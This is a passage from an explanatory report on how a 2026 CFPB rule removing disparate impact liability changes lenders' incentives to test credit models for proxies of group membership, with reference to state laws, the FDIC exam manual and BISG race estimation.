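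Many lenders will keep testing anyway. Mortgage lenders can still face claims under the Fair Housing Act, and any lender can face them in a state with its own disparate impact law. Earnest's settlement requires it to test its models every year. One commenter on the rule expected banks' compliance programmes to change very little, since states and private plaintiffs could still sue. Others wanted to keep measuring how their policies affect different groups, either for business reasons or because of the Community Reinvestment Act, a federal law that encourages banks to serve all of their local communities.

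These lenders asked the CFPB to confirm that they could keep estimating applicants' race for this purpose. It declined, saying that the guidance would be too detailed for a regulation and that it had no authority over the other laws. The FTC listed BISG, the usual method of making these estimates, among "dodgy statistical methodologies". A card company that tests its model to satisfy New Jersey therefore has no federal assurance that the testing is legally safe.

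The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which examines many smaller banks, removed disparate impact from its examination manual in August 2025 and now looks only for evidence of disparate treatment, according to OBA's *Disparate impact deleted from FDIC exam manual* (2025). Under the new rule, the CFPB's examiners would have no basis in the credit law for asking a card lender to adopt a less discriminatory model. Fewer outsiders will therefore see the results of lenders' tests, which will often stay inside the company unless a state investigator or a plaintiff obtains them.

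### Whether it pays to look

Under the effects test, a lender could be liable for a proxy in its model even if it had not checked for one and did not know it was there. Lenders therefore usually gained by finding the problem before someone else did.

The Senate committee intended the duty to explain decisions as a deterrent to discrimination, but the 2026 rule now gives some lenders a reason to avoid learning why their models decide as they do. A lender that never tests its model can truthfully say that it did not know about a proxy and so could not have intended one, whereas a lender that tests, finds a proxy and keeps it creates a record that a plaintiff could use to prove intent.

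A lender that finds a proxy and removes it is in a safer position, but the method matters. Dropping the eleven fields should be fairly easy to defend, because the lender stops using group membership. Searching hundreds of models for the one that approves the most people from group B is riskier, because someone might say the chosen model was designed to advantage that group.

A lender has the strongest incentive not to test its model for proxies if it makes no home loans and lends only in states without disparate impact laws. A national lender would have to test anyway to comply with the stricter states' laws. It could use a different model in each state, but if it uses one model everywhere, its test results for New Jersey will also be evidence of what it knew about its applicants in every other state.
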